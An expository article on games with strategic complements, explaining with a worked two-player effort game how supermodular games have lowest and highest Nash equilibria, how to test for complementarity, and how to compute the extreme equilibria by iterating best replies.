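# Worst and best Nash equilibria in games with strategic complements

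## Games, equilibria and the claim to be explained

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what all of them do. In some of these situations, which economists call games with strategic complements, each player wants to do more when the others do more. For example, a depositor has more reason to withdraw her money from a bank when other depositors are withdrawing theirs, and a manufacturer has more reason to adopt a technical standard when other manufacturers adopt it.

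Games of this kind can have more than one equilibrium. Bank depositors, for example, may all withdraw their money or all leave it in, because each does best by doing what the others do. In *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) proved that a broad class of these games has a lowest and a highest equilibrium. Under one further condition, the lowest is the worst equilibrium for every player and the highest is the best.

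### Players, strategies and payoffs

The textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium* (Osborne 2004) defines a game by its players, the actions available to each, and each player's preferences over lists of everybody's actions. An action can be a plan that covers many contingencies, so economists often call it a strategy. A strategy profile is a list with one strategy for each player. Each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices.

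A payoff is a number that represents how much a player likes a profile. In Osborne's definition, only the order of a player's own payoffs matters. If she gets 10 at one profile and 4 at another, she prefers the first, but this doesn't imply that she likes it two and a half times as much or that her 10 is worth the same as another player's 10.

Now take two partners who each choose an effort, a whole number from 0 to 5. A player's payoff is

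own effort × (1 + partner's effort) − cost of own effort,

and efforts of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cost 0, 0.5, 2, 5.5, 10 and 16.5. So each unit of effort earns 1 by itself, and another 1 for every unit the partner puts in. Call this the effort game. The table shows one player's payoff for every pair of efforts, with her best payoff in each column in bold.

| Own effort | Partner plays 0 | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 | Partner plays 4 | Partner plays 5 |
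|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | **0.5** | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0 | **2** | **4** | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | **6.5** | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | −6 | −2 | 2 | 6 | **10** | **14** |
| 5 | −11.5 | −6.5 | −1.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 13.5 |

The partner's payoffs come from the same table with the roles swapped. If one player chooses 3 and the other 2, the first gets 3 × 3 − 5.5 = 3.5 and the second gets 2 × 4 − 2 = 6.

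### Best replies and Nash equilibrium

A best reply is a strategy that gives a player her highest payoff against given strategies of the others. In the effort game, she can find hers by considering one unit of effort at a time. The five units reduce her payoff by 0.5, 1.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 6.5 in turn. If her partner plays 2, each unit also adds 3 to her payoff, so she gains from the first two units but not from the third. If her partner plays 3, each unit adds 4, and she gains from the third as well. The same calculation for the other cases shows that the best replies to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The efforts are strategic complements because a player's best reply never falls as her partner's effort rises.

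A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, so no player can gain by changing only her own. It is pure if each player chooses one strategy instead of randomising among several. The lowest and highest equilibria in Milgrom and Roberts's theorem are pure. Osborne interprets an equilibrium as a steady state among experienced players, in which each has learnt to predict the others' behaviour correctly and does the best she can given that prediction.

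A game may have no pure equilibrium, or more than one. Osborne's example of a game with none is matching pennies. Two people each show one side of a coin; the first wins a dollar from the second if the sides match and loses a dollar if they differ. Whatever the coins show, one player would have done better by showing the other side.

The effort game has three equilibria, (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4), with payoffs to each player of 4, 6.5 and 10 respectively. Efforts of 0 and 5 are never best replies, so no equilibrium contains them. An effort of 1 is a best reply only to 0, so no equilibrium contains it either. The best reply to each of the remaining efforts, 2, 3 and 4, is to match it.

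Milgrom and Roberts analyse a similar game, in which traders search for one another. A trader's chance of finding another depends on his own effort multiplied by the effort of the rest, and search is costly. In that game it is an equilibrium for nobody to search, because one trader's effort is wasted if the others make none. The "1 +" in the effort game rules out such an equilibrium, because a first unit of effort earns more than it costs even if the partner makes none.

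One outcome Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good for every player and better for at least one. In the effort game, (4,4) dominates (3,3), which dominates (2,2). The partners can still be stuck at (2,2). If one player raises her effort to 4 alone, her payoff falls from 4 to 2, although each would get 10 if they both did so. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, call this a coordination failure, meaning that everyone would gain from changing together but no single player has a reason to start.

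An outcome that dominates every equilibrium need not be an equilibrium itself. At (5,5) each partner gets 13.5, more than in any of the three equilibria, but either could get 14 by dropping to 4, so (5,5) is not an equilibrium. Equilibria also need not dominate one another. Osborne describes two people who want to go to a concert together, one preferring Bach and the other Stravinsky. Going together to either concert is an equilibrium, but they disagree about which is better.

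### Lower and higher profiles

Identifying a lowest equilibrium requires a way to order strategy profiles. In the usual order, one profile is at least as high as another if every player's strategy in it is at least as high as that player's strategy in the other. So (3,4) is higher than (2,4), because the first player's strategy is higher and the second player's is the same.

Under this rule, many pairs of profiles can't be ranked. Neither (2,4) nor (4,2) is higher, because player 1 does more in (4,2) and player 2 does more in (2,4). The same is true of (1,5) and (2,2), even though total effort is larger in (1,5). Two profiles can be ranked only if every player whose effort differs between them does more in the same profile.

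The lowest member of a set of profiles must lie below every other member. Milgrom and Roberts distinguish it from a minimal member, which has no other member below it. The set {(2,4), (4,2)} has two minimal members and no lowest one. The distinction doesn't come up with plain numbers, because any finite set of them has a lowest member.

### Incentives and payoffs

One player's choice can affect both another player's payoff and what that player wants to do, and people easily confuse the two effects. Cooper and John call the effect on payoffs a spillover (the more common word is externality) and reserve "strategic complementarity" for the effect on strategies. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer make the same distinction for firms in *Multimarket Oligopoly*. Two firms' products are strategic complements if more aggressive play by one raises the other's marginal profitability, meaning the profit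 from doing a little more, regardless of the effect on the other's total profit.

The effort game has both effects. Suppose a player chooses 2 and her partner moves from 2 to 3. Her payoff rises from 4 to 6 though her own effort is unchanged, which is a positive externality. Her gain from raising her own effort from 2 to 3 also rises, from −0.5 to +0.5, which is the complementarity.

Either effect can occur without the other. In one of Osborne's examples, two friends share a project, and each can work hard or goof off. A player gets 2 if both work, 1 if neither does, 3 if she alone goofs off and 0 if she alone works. Her friend's hard work raises her payoff by 2 whatever she does. But switching from goofing off to working lowers her payoff by 1 whether or not her friend works, so the friend's choice does not change her incentive to work.

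In the effort game, the highest equilibrium becomes the worst for both players if each also loses 6 for every unit of her partner's effort, perhaps because the two are rivals for a promotion. A player's own choice doesn't affect this loss, so the best replies and the equilibria stay the same. Each player's payoff becomes −8 at (2,2), −11.5 at (3,3) and −14 at (4,4). The players' ranking of the equilibria therefore depends on the externalities, even though complementarity determines where the equilibria are.

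### The claim and where it came from

The claim is that a game with strategic complements has at least one pure equilibrium. It also has a lowest equilibrium, in which every player uses the lowest strategy she uses in any equilibrium, and a highest equilibrium, in which every player uses the highest strategy she uses in any equilibrium. If, in addition, no player's payoff falls when the others raise their strategies and she keeps hers fixed, the lowest equilibrium is the worst for every player and the highest is the best.

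The table shows all of this for the effort game, but for games in general it has to be proved. An equilibrium has to exist, and matching pennies shows that this can fail. The players' lowest equilibrium strategies also have to belong to the same equilibrium, although in principle each might come from a different one. The ranking by payoff needs an argument too, because a player's own strategy changes between the low equilibrium and the high one, and the condition on externalities applies only when her strategy stays fixed. Milgrom and Roberts call the proof of the ranking "obvious", and it is short once the extreme equilibria have been shown to exist.

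These results were developed over about a decade. Donald Topkis introduced supermodular games, the formal class behind most of this theory, in 1979. According to Milgrom and Roberts, he showed that best replies rise in such games, that a pure equilibrium exists, and that the set of equilibria has a smallest and a largest member, and he gave a procedure for computing these two. Bulow and colleagues introduced the term "strategic complements" in 1985, in a study of firms that compete in several markets at once. Cooper and John applied the idea to macroeconomics in 1988 to explain how an economy can get stuck at low activity. They ranked equilibria by payoff, but only symmetric ones, in which everyone does the same thing. Vives (1990), in *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities*, showed that an equilibrium always exists and that the set of equilibria has at least a minimum and a maximum,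 without the usual assumption that payoffs are quasiconcave (roughly, that a player's payoff has a single peak as she varies her own strategy). In the same year, Milgrom and Roberts stated the payoff ranking for supermodular games in general. They also proved that the two extreme equilibria bound much more than equilibrium play, including whatever players can reach through a wide range of learning processes. A survey by Vives and Vravosinos (2024), *Strategic complementarity in games*, credits the ranking to both 1990 papers.

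### Why a lowest equilibrium is not automatic

The game of chicken shows what can go wrong. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Let swerving be the low strategy and driving on the high one, with these payoffs (first driver's payoff first):

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| First driver drives on | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

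The game has two pure equilibria, in each of which one driver swerves and the other drives on. Neither gains by switching, because driving on would cause a crash and reduce the swerving driver's payoff from 1 to 0, while swerving would reduce the other driver's payoff from 3 to 2.

In Chicken, a lowest equilibrium would have to combine each driver's lowest equilibrium strategy. Each driver swerves in one of the two equilibria, so both would swerve. This is not an equilibrium, because either driver would rather drive on and get 3. Similarly, both drivers would have to drive on in a highest equilibrium, but then they would crash, and either would rather have swerved. Neither of the two equilibria is higher than the other, so Chicken has no lowest or highest equilibrium.

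Driving on instead of swerving gains a driver 1 if the other swerves and loses her 1 if the other drives on, so a higher strategy by one driver makes the higher strategy less attractive to the other. Economists call this strategic substitutes. *On the (Non-)Lattice Structure of the Equilibrium Set* (Roy and Sabarwal, 2007) proves that in such games two different equilibria are never comparable. To see why when every player has a single best reply to whatever the others do, suppose one equilibrium lies above another. Each player in the higher equilibrium faces others who do at least as much as in the lower one, so with strategic substitutes she wants to do no more than she did there. No player's strategy is therefore higher, and the two equilibria are the same.

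Vives and Vravosinos describe a way around this for two players, which is to reverse the order of one player's strategies. In chicken, this means counting swerving as the high strategy for the second driver only. When the first driver moves up to driving on, the second now wants to move up to swerving, so chicken becomes a game with strategic complements. It now has a lowest equilibrium, in which the first driver swerves and the second drives on. The players still don't agree on which equilibrium is worst, because this one is the worst for the first driver and the best for the second. The method fails with three drivers, each of whom wants to swerve when any other drives on, because at least two of them must have their strategies in the same order.

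## Checking that a game has strategic complements

A test for strategic complements has to start with an order on each player's strategies, since reversing the order of one driver's strategies turned chicken into a game with strategic complements. In the effort game, the obvious order is the usual one for the numbers from 0 to 5. If a strategy has several parts, such as a price and an advertising budget, analysts usually count one strategy as at least as high as another if no part of it is lower. Some pairs of strategies then can't be ranked, as with profiles.

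With the orders in place, the analyst checks four conditions. Milgrom and Roberts define a supermodular game as one that meets all of them for every player:

1. Her strategy set is a complete lattice.
2. Her payoff has an upper limit and meets a continuity requirement.
3. Her payoff is supermodular in her own strategy when the others' strategies stay fixed.
4. Her payoff has increasing differences in her own strategy and the others' strategies.

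### The strategy set and continuity

The join of two strategies is the lowest strategy that is at least as high as both, and their meet is the highest strategy that is no higher than either. Suppose a firm chooses a level of quality and a level of advertising, each a whole number from 0 to 3. The join of (3,1) and (1,2) is (3,2), the larger number in each position, and their meet is (1,1), the smaller number in each position. A set is a lattice if every two of its members have a join and a meet in the set, so the firm's 16 combinations form a lattice.

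The firm's options stop being a lattice if its budget covers only 4 units in total. It can still choose (3,1) or (1,2), but any option at least as high as both in each activity takes 5 or more units. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the set of pairs of numbers that add up to at most 1. A fixed budget shared between activities is a common reason the first condition fails.

In a complete lattice, every collection of strategies has a join and a meet, not just every pair. All finite lattices are complete, and so is the set of numbers from 0 to 1 with both ends included. Without 1, the set has no highest member, so a player who always wants to do more has no best reply.

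The second condition prevents a similar problem with payoffs. Suppose a player can choose any number from 0 to 1 and earns the number she chooses, except that choosing exactly 1 earns her nothing. She can always improve on a choice below 1 by moving closer to 1, so no choice is best. The condition rules out drops like this one at the limit of a rising or falling sequence of her own strategies. It also rules out jumps in her payoff at the limit of such a sequence of the others' strategies. Finite games, such as the effort game, always satisfy this condition.

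### Supermodularity and increasing differences

A payoff f is supermodular in a player's own strategy if, for any two of her strategies a and b,

f(a) + f(b) ≤ f(meet of a and b) + f(join of a and b).

If the firm's quality and advertising can each be 0 or 1, the only case that matters is

profit(1,0) + profit(0,1) ≤ profit(0,0) + profit(1,1).

Rearranging gives profit(1,1) − profit(0,1) ≥ profit(1,0) − profit(0,0). Higher quality adds at least as much to profit when the firm advertises as when it doesn't, so the two parts of its strategy complement each other. The condition always holds when a strategy is a single number, as *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) points out. The smaller of two numbers is their meet and the larger is their join, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

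The fourth condition, increasing differences, links the players. A player's payoff has increasing differences if her gain from switching to any higher strategy does not fall when the other players raise their strategies. In a finite two-player game, it is enough to compare neighbouring strategies, because the gain from a larger step is the sum of the gains from the small steps that make it up. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) defines supermodularity by this comparison, but in a strict version that requires the gain to rise.

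The next table does this for the effort game. Each entry is a player's gain from one more unit of effort.

| Own effort rises | Partner plays 0 | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 | Partner plays 4 | Partner plays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| from 1 to 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| from 2 to 3 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
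| from 3 to 4 | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| from 4 to 5 | −5.5 | −4.5 | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Each entry is 1 more than the entry to its left, so the game passes even the strict version of the test. It would also pass with any other list of effort costs, because an extra unit of effort costs the same whatever the partner does.

For smooth payoffs, the analyst can use derivatives instead. Milgrom and Roberts consider finitely many players, each of whom chooses one or more numbers from closed intervals, with payoffs that are twice continuously differentiable. Such a game is supermodular if two kinds of cross derivative are never negative:

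- ∂²f/∂x∂z ≥ 0, where x and z are two parts of the player's own strategy;
- ∂²f/∂x∂y ≥ 0, where x is a part of her own strategy and y is a part of another player's.

The first inequality gives supermodularity and the second gives increasing differences. Neither restricts ∂²f/∂x², so a player's payoff can have several peaks as she varies her own strategy. If effort could be any number from 0 to 5, a player's payoff would be x(1 + y) − c(x), where x is her own effort and y is her partner's. Its derivative with respect to x is 1 + y − c′(x), and the derivative of that with respect to y is 1, which is positive. The search game's cross derivative is also positive. It is a constant that measures how easily traders find one another.

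### Why best replies rise

These conditions make a player's best replies rise when other players raise their strategies. Topkis proved this in what is now called his monotonicity theorem. The proof takes only a few lines when strategies are single numbers.

Take two profiles of the other players' strategies, one at least as high as the other, and call them "low" and "high". Let a be a best reply to low and b a best reply to high. Suppose that a is larger than b, so that the player seems to do less when the others do more. Because a is a best reply to low,

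f(a, low) − f(b, low) ≥ 0.

By increasing differences, the gain from playing a instead of b is at least as large against high:

f(a, high) − f(b, high) ≥ f(a, low) − f(b, low) ≥ 0.

But b is a best reply to high, so the first of these differences can't be positive. Both differences are therefore zero, so a is also a best reply to high, and b is also a best reply to low.

Now let a be the highest best reply to low and b the highest best reply to high. If a were larger than b, then a would be a best reply to high that is above the highest one, which is impossible. Let a and b instead be the lowest best replies to low and high. If a were larger than b, then b would be a best reply to low that is below the lowest one, which is also impossible. So neither the highest nor the lowest best reply can fall when the other players raise their strategies.

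The theorem is about highest and lowest best replies because a player may have more than one best reply. Suppose the third unit of effort cost 4 instead of 3.5. A player whose partner plays 3 would then be indifferent between 2 and 3. Her lowest best replies to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would be 1, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 4, and her highest would be 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Neither list falls as her partner's effort rises. If increasing differences hold strictly, a can't be larger than b, so best replies never fall, however the player breaks ties.

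When strategies have several parts, a and b may not be comparable, so the argument uses supermodularity. Against low, a is at least as good as the meet of a and b. Supermodularity then implies that the join is at least as good as b against low, and increasing differences imply the same against high. Since b is a best reply to high, the join is too. A similar argument shows that the meet is a best reply to low.

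Topkis's theorem gives conditions under which the best choice moves in one direction as a parameter rises. Economists call such results monotone comparative statics. The parameter can be anything the chooser takes as given, and here it is the other players' strategies. Economists also apply the theorem with a parameter from outside the game, such as a tax, to predict how equilibria move.

### Taking logarithms

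Some games fail the test for supermodularity even though each player's best reply rises with the other players' actions. Milgrom and Roberts explain that supermodularity is a cardinal property, which depends on the size of payoff differences, while their conclusions depend only on the order of each player's payoffs. An analyst may therefore replace a player's payoff with any increasing function of it, such as its logarithm, and test again without changing the best replies or equilibria.

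Price competition is the main example. Suppose two firms sell competing products to 1,000 customers, and each firm's share is proportional to e^(−price). This is a simple case of logit demand, a standard model of how buyers choose among products. The first firm has a unit cost of 1 and considers raising its price from 3 to 4:

| | First firm's profit at price 3 | First firm's profit at price 4 | Change | Share of profit kept |
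|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's price is 1 | 238 | 142 | −96 | 60% |
| Rival's price is 2 | 538 | 358 | −180 | 66% |

When the rival raises its price, the change in the first firm's profit from raising its own price falls from −96 to −180, so increasing differences fail. The higher rival price brings the first firm more customers, so it has more of them to lose. But it keeps a larger share of its profit. The change in log profit depends only on that share, and it rises from −0.52 to −0.41.

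The general argument is just as short. With a constant unit cost c, the profit from price p is (p − c) × demand, and its logarithm is

log(p − c) + log(demand).

The first term does not involve the rivals' prices, so whether log profit has increasing differences depends only on the demand term. The condition holds if the firm's demand becomes no more sensitive to its own price, in percentage terms, when rivals raise theirs. Milgrom and Roberts list linear, logit and constant-elasticity-of-substitution demand among the forms that meet this requirement, and prove that each gives only one pure equilibrium. With constant elasticity of substitution, a 1% change in the relative price of two goods always changes their relative sales by the same fixed percentage. Logarithms also help in other fields, for example in Jennifer Reinganum's model of firms racing to patent an innovation.

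Taking logarithms of payoffs doesn't always make them supermodular. Vives and Vravosinos describe firms that each sell several products under logit demand. Each firm's best prices rise with its rivals' prices, but neither its profit nor its log profit is supermodular in its own prices.

### Weaker conditions

An analyst can avoid searching for the right transformation by using a condition that depends only on the order of payoffs. Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, replaced increasing differences with single crossing. Under single crossing, a player who likes a higher strategy at least as much as a lower one when the others' strategies are low must still do so when the others raise theirs, and a strict preference must remain strict. Her gain from choosing the higher strategy may fall as long as these preferences hold. In the pricing example, the changes of −96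 and −180 violate increasing differences but are consistent with single crossing, because the firm prefers the lower price in both cases.

Quasi-supermodularity weakens supermodularity in the same way. It requires that if a is at least as good as the meet of a and b, then the join of a and b is at least as good as b, and if a is strictly better than the meet, then the join is strictly better than b. Together the two conditions are enough for Topkis's conclusion.

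They are also necessary if best choices have to rise for every set of strategies the player might have available. If single crossing fails for some pair of strategies and the player has only those two to choose from, her highest or lowest best reply will fall when the others raise their strategies. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, found that when only two situations are compared, such as a firm's choices under a tax and under a subsidy, neither payoff function has to be quasi-supermodular if a third one that is can be placed between them. In a game, though, best replies have to rise between every two comparable profiles.

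*Iterated weak dominance and interval-dominance supermodular games* (Sobel 2019) gives an example in which increasing differences fail harmlessly. In this variant of the search game, a player's results rise with effort up to 1, fall between 1 and 3, and then rise again. Where results fall, extra effort does more damage the more effort the others make. But raising effort within that range also increases a player's costs and worsens her results, so no player wants to do it. For some parameter values, the game still has several equilibria that can be ranked by payoff.

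Sobel's paper uses an even weaker condition, interval dominance, which John Quah and Bruno Strulovici introduced. It applies the single-crossing requirement to two strategies only if the higher one is at least as good as everything between them before the other players raise their strategies. Suppose strategies 0, 1 and 2 earn a player 0, 2 and 1 when the others do little, and 1, 2 and 0 when they do more. She prefers 2 to 0 in the first case and 0 to 2 in the second, so single crossing fails. Interval dominance still holds because strategy 1 is best in both cases. The failure of single crossing would affect her best choice only if strategy 1 were unavailable and she could still choose 0 or 2. Sobel proves that Milgrom and Roberts's main theorem still holds under interval dominance, but calls the extension small and knows of no economic application where it gives a new insight.

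Another line of work relaxes the first condition. Che, Kim and Kojima (2019), in *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices*, a paper they revised in March 2026, replace lattices with what they call pseudo lattices. One of their examples is the set

(0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (2,1), (1,2), (3,3).

Both (2,1) and (1,2) are at least as high as (1,0) and (0,1), but neither is higher than the other. So (1,0) and (0,1) have no join, and the set is not a lattice. In a pseudo lattice, two strategies may have several such minimal upper bounds, and several maximal lower bounds, as long as they have at least one of each. Any finite set with a highest and a lowest member is a pseudo lattice. With the other conditions suitably adapted, a game on pseudo lattices still has a lowest and a highest pure equilibrium. This extension matters most for randomised strategies, because the probability distributions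 over a player's strategies often don't form a lattice.

The same paper covers price competition between firms that sell identical products, where single crossing can fail. Suppose a firm has a unit cost of 2 and its rival charges 1. The firm sells nothing at a price of 3 or 5, so it is indifferent between them. If the rival raises its price to 4, the firm makes a profit at 3 but still sells nothing at 5, so 5 is now worse than 3. Only the part of single crossing that deals with indifference fails. Che and colleagues use the part about strict preferences, which still holds, to prove that an equilibrium exists when the list of possible prices is finite.

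### Reversing the order

Weaker conditions don't help when a player wants to do less as the others do more. If there are only two players and both are like this, reversing the order of one player's strategies helps, as it did in chicken. With smooth payoffs, replacing player 2's strategy s with −s changes the sign of the cross derivative in both players' payoffs, so two negative cross derivatives become positive. Both signs change because each cross derivative is taken once with respect to player 2's strategy.

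Some two-player games have strategic complements only once one player's strategies are ranked in reverse order. The standard example is a duopoly in which each firm chooses its output, and higher output by one makes extra output less profitable for the other. Milgrom and Roberts apply the same method to two oil firms that own neighbouring tracts of land. Each firm would like to wait and see what the other finds, so early drilling by one makes early drilling less attractive to the other. The game is supermodular if frequent early drilling is treated as the high strategy for one firm and the low strategy for the other.

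Reversing the order of a player's actions can't turn matching pennies into a game with strategic complements. One player wants to match and the other wants to differ, and reversing one player's order only swaps these roles.

With more players, whether relabelling actions can turn substitutes into complements depends on who affects whom. Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, studies networks in which each player has two actions and only neighbours affect her incentives. Swapping the names of one player's actions turns substitutes into complements, and vice versa, on each of her links. Doing this for both players on a link restores the original effect. To turn a game of substitutes into one of complements, the analyst therefore has to relabel the actions of exactly one player on every link.

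Neary proves that this is possible exactly when the network is bipartite, meaning that the players divide into two groups and every link joins players in different groups. A network of buyers and sellers is bipartite, and so is a ring of four players, where the analyst can relabel every other player. A ring of three is not, which is why reversal failed for chicken with three drivers. Every network that is not bipartite contains a ring with an odd number of players, so reversal fails for the same reason.

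Bipartite networks are also exactly those on which every two-action game with strategic substitutes has a pure equilibrium. On a bipartite network, relabelling one group's actions gives a game with strategic complements. That game has a pure equilibrium, which remains an equilibrium when the original labels are restored. For other networks, Neary constructs a game in which each player on a ring with an odd number of players wants to do the opposite of the player before her. In a pure equilibrium the actions would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of players. On bipartite networks, reversing one group's order also works when players have more than two actions, provided that each player's actions can be ranked from lowest to highest.

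### Choosing the right variable

An analyst can also change which strategies count as higher by describing the same strategies in different terms. Milgrom and Roberts's example is an arms race in which two countries each plan their armaments for many years ahead. A country benefits from having more arms than its opponent, but each extra unit of advantage is worth less than the last, and each extra unit bought in the same year costs more. The game is supermodular if one plan counts as higher than another when it gives the country at least as large a stock of arms every year, but not if plans are compared by the amounts bought each year.

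Ordering plans by stocks can give a different result from ordering them by purchases. Suppose a tenth of a country's arms wears out each year. Under plan A it buys 10 units and then 2, so it holds 10 in the first year and 11 in the second. Under plan B it buys 4 and then 6, so it holds 4 and then 9.6. Plan A is higher in stocks, but the plans can't be ranked by purchases because A buys more in the first year and less in the second.

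Purchases fail the third condition because a country's purchases in different years are substitutes. Most of the arms it buys in the first year still exist in the second, which reduces the value of buying more that year. Its stocks in different years are complements. A country with more arms this year needs to buy fewer to reach any given stock next year, and because the last units bought are the most expensive, adding another unit to next year's stock costs it less.

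The fourth condition also holds for stocks. When the opponent has more arms, a country's advantage is smaller and an extra unit is worth more to it.

### Echenique's objection

An analyst who may reverse orders and redefine variables might ask whether any game can be made to fit. Echenique (2001), in *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, proved that every game with at least two pure equilibria can, in the sense that its strategy profiles can be ordered so that best replies never fall as the profile rises. He ranks one equilibrium lowest and another highest, and leaves the other profiles unranked among themselves. Each equilibrium is a best reply to itself, so the best reply to the lowest profile is the lowest profile, and the best reply to the highest is the highest.

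In the effort game, for example, an analyst could order the profiles so that (4,4) is the lowest, (2,2) is the highest, and the other 34 are in between. The game would then have a lowest and a highest equilibrium, but the analyst would learn nothing from them about how the partners play, because every profile lies between the two.

Echenique concludes that complementarity alone predicts very little and is useful only with other structure in a game. The result is more limited for games with a single pure equilibrium. If such a game is finite and best replies are unique, a suitable order exists only if players who keep replying to one another's last moves never cycle.

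The objection depends on an order that the test in this section doesn't allow, for two reasons. First, Echenique orders whole profiles directly, whereas Milgrom and Roberts's conditions start from an order on each player's own strategies and build the order on profiles from those. Without an order for each player, we can't ask whether she gains when the others raise their strategies, so we can't state the payoff ranking. Second, an analyst needs to know two equilibria before constructing Echenique's order. Vives and Vravosinos make this second point, and add that such a construction is not very useful in practice. They write that many games don't have strategic complements if the order is part of the description of the game. The effort game passed with the ordinary order of efforts and a table of payoff differences, neither of which requires knowing an equilibrium.

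If the order is fixed in advance, data can also contradict a claim of complementarity. Vives and Vravosinos cite a 2019 study by Mary Amiti and colleagues of prices in Belgian manufacturing. Large firms responded strongly to their competitors' prices, in the direction complementarity implies, while small firms showed no such response.

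## Finding the lowest and highest equilibria

An analyst can find the lowest and highest equilibria of a game with strategic complements without listing the others. To find the lowest, the analyst starts all players at their lowest strategies, replaces each strategy with that player's lowest best reply to the others' current strategies, and repeats until no strategy changes. To find the highest, the analyst starts all players at their highest strategies and uses their highest best replies instead.

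In the effort game, the best replies to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, so the two runs are:

- from below: (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), (2,2);
- from above: (5,5), (4,4), (4,4).

The runs end at the lowest and highest equilibria, and neither comes across (3,3).

If nothing changes in a round, every player is already using a best reply, so the run has stopped at an equilibrium. The run from below also stays at or below every equilibrium. This is true at the start because the run begins at the lowest profile. Suppose it is still true for some equilibrium after a few rounds. Best replies rise with the others' strategies, so each player's lowest best reply to the current profile is no higher than her lowest best reply to that equilibrium, which is no higher than her equilibrium strategy. The next profile is therefore also at or below the equilibrium.

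A player may have several best replies, so the analyst has to use the lowest one on the way up. Suppose the third unit of effort cost 3 instead of 3.5. A player whose partner plays 2 would then be indifferent between 2 and 3, and (2,2) would still be an equilibrium. If the analyst used the highest best replies, the run from below would continue past (2,2) and stop at (3,3).

### Deleting dominated strategies

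This argument covers pure equilibria in finite games. Milgrom and Roberts's main theorem, Theorem 5, also covers infinite games and other kinds of behaviour. It uses dominance. One strategy dominates another if it earns the player more whatever the others do. A player who maximises her payoff never uses a dominated strategy. If the others know this, they can rule that strategy out, and some of their own strategies may then become dominated. The strategies that survive every round of this elimination are called serially undominated.

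Milgrom and Roberts prove that in a supermodular game each player has a lowest and a highest serially undominated strategy. The profile of these lowest strategies is a Nash equilibrium, and so is the profile of these highest strategies.

In the effort game, whatever the partner does, an effort of 1 beats 0 by at least 0.5 and 4 beats 5 by at least 0.5, so the first round of deletion leaves efforts from 1 to 4. Once both players have ruled out 0 and 5, an effort of 2 beats 1 by at least 0.5, so the second round leaves efforts from 2 to 4. Deletion stops there because each remaining effort is the best reply to itself. The bounds after each round are the same ones that the two runs of best replies produce.

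To see why they always agree, suppose that deletion has so far left only profiles between two limits, "low" and "high". Let b be a player's lowest best reply to low, and let z be any strategy of hers that is not at least as high as b. Then the join of b and z dominates z. For any profile x of the others between low and high,

f(join, x) − f(z, x) ≥ f(join, low) − f(z, low) ≥ f(b, low) − f(meet, low) > 0.

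The first step uses increasing differences. Since the join is at least as high as z, switching from z to the join gains at least as much against x as against low. The second step is the definition of supermodularity, rearranged. The last expression is positive because the meet lies below b, the lowest best reply to low, and so is not itself a best reply to low.

When strategies are single numbers, z is smaller than b, so the join is b, the meet is z, and b itself dominates z. When strategies have several parts, the dominating strategy can take some parts from b and others from z. Suppose a firm's lowest best reply to low is (2,1), meaning a quality of 2 and an advertising level of 1, and the firm considers (0,3). The join is (2,3), so the firm does better by raising its quality to 2 and keeping its advertising at 3.

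A symmetric argument applies to the upper limit. Any strategy that isn't at or below a player's highest best reply to high does worse than its meet with that best reply. One round of deletion therefore moves the lower limit up to the lowest best replies to low, and the upper limit down to the highest best replies to high. It can't move them any further, because a best reply to a profile that is still possible can't be dominated.

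### Convergence and continuity

The lower limit never falls. It starts at the players' lowest strategies, so the first round can only raise it or leave it unchanged. If one round raises it, the next can't lower it, because best replies rise with the others' strategies. By the same reasoning, the upper limit never rises. In a finite game both limits must eventually stop changing, and the points where they stop are equilibria.

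In an infinite game, the players' strategies may keep changing forever. *Supermodularity*, a set of lecture slides by Yildiz, describes an employer who contributes capital K and a worker who contributes labour L. Together they produce K^α × L^β, and each gets half the output, minus their own contribution. If α and β are both 1/3, there are two pure equilibria, one in which neither contributes anything and one in which each contributes 1/216. If contributions are measured in units of 1/216, each player's best reply is the square root of the other's contribution.

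Suppose neither player can contribute more than 16 of these units. The run from above is then 16, 4, 2, 1.41, 1.19, 1.09 and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it. The run from below stops immediately at 0, since a player's best reply is 0 when the other contributes nothing.

Because the strategy sets are complete lattices, a rising or falling sequence like this always has a limit among the strategies. The proof needs continuity to show that this limit is an equilibrium. Suppose some player could gain by switching from her limit strategy to another strategy, x, while the others keep theirs. Milgrom and Roberts's continuity condition implies that x would also have beaten her strategy in some late round of the procedure. This is impossible, because her strategy in that round was a best reply to the profile before it.

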